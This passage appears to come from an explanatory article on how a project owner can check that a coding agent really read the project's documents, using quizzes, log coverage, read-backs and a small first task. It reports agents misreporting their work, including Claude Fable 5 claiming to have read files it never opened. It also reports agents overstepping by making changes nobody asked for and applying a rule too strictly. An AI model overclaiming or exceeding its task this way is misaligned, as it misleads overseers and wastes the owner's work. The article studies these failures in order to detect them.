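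The owner can make a false pass less likely by never asking about the same document twice. Ten questions on ten different documents give a false pass 7 per cent of the time, and eleven bring that below 5 per cent. In the storage literature, *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) treats a server's replies as a statistical test and gives separate conditions for challenges that can repeat and challenges that can't.

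### Allowing for mistakes

An agent that has read everything can still get a question wrong. If *r* is 0.95, it will miss at least one of ten questions 40 per cent of the time, and an owner who insists on ten correct answers will raise a lot of false alarms. Allowing one error helps the prepared agent, but it helps the unprepared one too:

| Pass mark, with *r* = 0.95 | Agent that read everything fails | Agent that skipped a fifth passes |
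|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 40% | 8% |
| At least 9 out of 10 | 9% | 32% |
| At least 27 out of 30 | 6% | 8% |

Only a longer test keeps both kinds of error low, and thirty questions is a lot for a project with 20 documents. A better option is to keep the strict pass mark and treat a wrong answer as a reason to investigate. The owner can check the log to see whether the agent received the relevant lines, then have it reread them. That costs a few cents, while a false pass could waste a day.

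For harder questions, *r* may be well below 0.95. In OverclaimBench, agents that had received all the evidence for a planted defect reported it 83.2 per cent of the time. Spotting a defect is harder than recalling a retry limit, but if *r* were 0.832 for the owner's questions, an agent that had read everything would get all ten right only 16 per cent of the time.

### What a pass says about one agent

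The chance that a passing agent has skipped something depends on both the false-pass rate and how many agents skip documents. Bayes' rule combines the two to give the share of passing agents that were prepared. A false-pass rate of 14 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a passing agent has a 14 per cent chance of having skipped something.

OverclaimBench suggests a starting figure of 32 per cent, the share of runs in which agents touched every file. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 320 have read all the documents and the other 680 have each skipped a fifth. With *r* = 1, all 320 prepared agents answer ten questions correctly, and so do about 93 of the others. Of these 413 passes, 77 per cent come from agents that read everything. Ten correct answers therefore raise the owner's confidence in the agent's reading from 32 to 77 per cent, which still leaves a nearly one in four chance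 that it skipped something.

The assumption that each agent skipped a fifth roughly fits the same research. When Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents, agents left an average of 13.1 per cent of files untouched. Only 57 per cent of runs were incomplete, so an incomplete run missed about 23 per cent on average. But some missed a handful of files and others nearly all of them, which matters because the agents that skipped least are the most likely to pass. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

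| Assumption | Chance that an agent with ten correct answers read everything |
|---|---|
| As above | 77% |
| Only 19% of agents read everything | 64% |
| The others each skipped one document instead of four | 43% |
| Half of the others skipped one document and half skipped seven | 59% |
| The ten questions cover ten different documents | 87% |

The 19 per cent in the second row is the share of OverclaimBench runs in which agents received every unique line, a stricter standard than touching every file. All the figures assume that one answer doesn't affect the next. At the booking service, an agent could easily break this assumption by opening the status file to answer the first question and finding the answer to the second there.

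An owner who has the log doesn't need to estimate *f*, because a script can count what the agent received. Questions are a slow way to measure coverage, so the owner could save them for what a log can't show.

### Random or targeted questions

Random questions are good at showing that an agent has skipped something, but poor at showing that it knows one particular fact. In an infrastructure review that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all of about 100 files but had never opened 22 of them. The unread files were concentrated in a few folders, such as those for monitoring and costs, and one of these files held the only planted defect. Questions about ten different files chosen at random would have had about a 93 per cent chance of covering at least one unread file, but only a 10 per cent chance of covering the file with the defect.

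Some documents are also much more costly to miss. Suppose the chance that an agent hasn't read the status file is 68 per cent times a fifth, or 13.6 per cent, and that an agent that doesn't know about the caching decision will waste a working day of 480 minutes. A question about that decision catches nine in ten of these agents, so on average it saves

0.136 × 0.9 × 480 ≈ 59 minutes.

A question on a random document has a one in twenty chance of concerning the status file, so it saves about 3 minutes of that loss, plus a little more for documents where a mistake takes minutes to fix. The 59-minute figure is probably too high, because agents are likely to read 20 short documents more thoroughly than the hundreds of files in OverclaimBench, and not every agent that missed the decision would build a cache. But even if the risk were a tenth as large, one targeted question would save about six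 minutes, and the owner can ask it in less than a minute.

Passing targeted questions doesn't show whether the agent has read the other 19 documents. If the questions always come from the status file and the agent's notes record this, later agents may read only that file. The owner could ask two or three fixed questions about the facts that would do the most harm if the agent got them wrong, and add a few random questions that change each time.

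Ateniese and colleagues face a similar problem. Random checks can't reliably detect the loss of a very small part of a file, but even one wrong bit can make an encrypted file useless. They add redundant data so that the customer can recover from small losses. Repeating the caching decision in the instruction file gives the owner a similar backup, but a question about that decision will then no longer show whether the agent read the status file.

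### What the reading costs

When a check makes an agent read more, the owner pays for the reading and for whatever the agent does as a result. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. It tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular Python projects, and 138 tasks collected for the study from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files.

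Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open-weight model. They worked without an instruction file, with a model-generated one, and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the project's tests passed afterwards.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Extra steps per task | Change in cost |
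|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% (*p* = 0.87) | 2.45 | +20% |
| Generated by a model | Less popular projects | −2% (*p* = 0.37) | 3.92 | +23% |
| Written by developers | Less popular projects | +2.4% (*p* = 0.21) | 3.34 | +19% |

The *p*-values show that chance could easily explain all three changes in success, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe the 19 per cent as a maximum, but it matches the rise in the four agents' combined cost. Their figures for GPT-5.2 show a larger increase, from 38 to 54 cents per task.

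The agents did act on what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though its text was already in context. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to instructions that agents can't find elsewhere in the project.

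The developers' files raised Claude Code's average cost from $1.15 to $1.30 per task, and for one booking service, 15 cents is little to spend to avoid losing a day. It matters more that the files didn't clearly improve the work. But tests for a bug fix rarely detect whether an agent has brought back an idea the team abandoned, and a status file contains different information from a general overview. In KC and Budathoki's tests, handoff notes saved the agents a lot of work.

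Other studies disagree about time and token use but mostly agree about success. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from 10 projects with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99 and produced 16.58 per cent less output, though median total token use hardly changed. They didn't test whether the code was correct. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects and found no measurable effect on success. The experiment was so small that it would have missed a 30-point improvement 43 per cent of the time.

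Khatri's examples help explain why reading an instruction file may not raise an agent's success rate. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents made design or programming mistakes that no fact in such a file would have prevented. A file could still save time. One project's file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran it an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the warning and 3.67 times without it.

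An owner can't easily settle the question for a single project. *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't* reports that the amount of new text the agent took in varied six-fold across ten runs of the same task on the same code. For *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) spent about $2,000 optimising documents for three projects. The better of their two methods raised the average score by 4.9 points, but they couldn't distinguish this gain from the normal variation between runs. Even so, a maintainer of one project found that its documents contained knowledge people gain only by working on the project.

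Reading a document can also make an agent's work worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents on small web applications with and without a 278-word rules file. Three agents' scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 points, but Codex's fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. One rule said that any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, must require a key to prevent duplicates, and another told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex had read the file and would have passed any test of recall, but it required the key in parts of the application where the task hadn't asked for it, so ordinary requests failed.

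### A complete check of the booking service

The following check combines the approaches. It was made up for this example, and nobody has tested it as a protocol. Suppose the owner wants an agent to make the booking calendar faster. This time, the status file records the commit at which it was accurate.

1. The owner compares that commit with the current one, lists any changes, and asks the database which migrations have run. The table migration is among them, so the owner corrects the status file and the answer key before asking anything.
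2. The agent reads the status file and the guide to the calendar code. A script then searches the log for every line of both, and finds that the agent printed only the first 60 lines of the guide. The owner tells it to read the rest.
3. The owner asks three questions that a fresh session without the documents got wrong: the retry limit, the decision about caching and the reason for it, and how long the service keeps cancelled bookings. The agent gets the first two right but answers the third with "30 days", when the team hasn't decided. The owner corrects it.
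4. The agent restates where the work stands and what it will do, and waits. Its plan includes changing the retry limit in several older modules to 7, which nobody has asked for. The owner tells it to leave them alone.
5. The agent starts on the calendar in a copy of the project. It lets each visitor's browser keep the calendar for five minutes, which would bring back the double bookings. The owner rejects the change before it reaches customers.

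The agent that printed 60 lines is based on a case from the developer's 52-run experiment, in which an agent read the first 60 lines of a 142-line AGENTS.md and never saw the section most relevant to its task.

| Part of the check | What it catches that the other parts could miss |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the project | A statement that was true when someone wrote it but no longer is |
| Log coverage | An unread passage that none of the questions or the first task happens to need |
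| Filtered questions | A wrong belief that the agent wouldn't mention in its plan |
| Read-back | A plan that goes beyond the task, or follows a rule too strictly |
| Small first task | A decision that the agent can recite but doesn't apply |

A person also needs to act on the comparison with the project. Xu and Wu think agents that notice a conflict still follow the outdated file because developers train models to prioritize instructions, and the harness presents the file as instructions but the code only as tool output. When Xu and Wu told two agents to follow the code and report every inconsistency, both reported conflicts in all 160 runs. The owner could ask for the same report in the read-back, without telling the agent to follow the code, and then decide which source is right.

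Multiplying the false-pass rates of the parts would be a mistake, because the parts often won't fail independently. If three parts each passed 20 per cent of unprepared agents and their failures were independent, only 0.8 per cent would pass all three. But an agent that finds the caching decision with one search could answer the question, write a sensible plan and avoid the cache in its first task without reading anything else. A mistake in the owner's understanding could also affect the answer key, the review of the plan and the judgment of the first task.

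Not every part of the check needs repeating each session. The owner can reuse the log script and the command that lists migrations with almost no effort, but a new trap takes time to prepare. Once the agent has learned why its calendar idea failed, repeating that task tests only whether it remembers the correction. If the agent is only fixing a spelling mistake on the website, the read-back alone would probably be enough.
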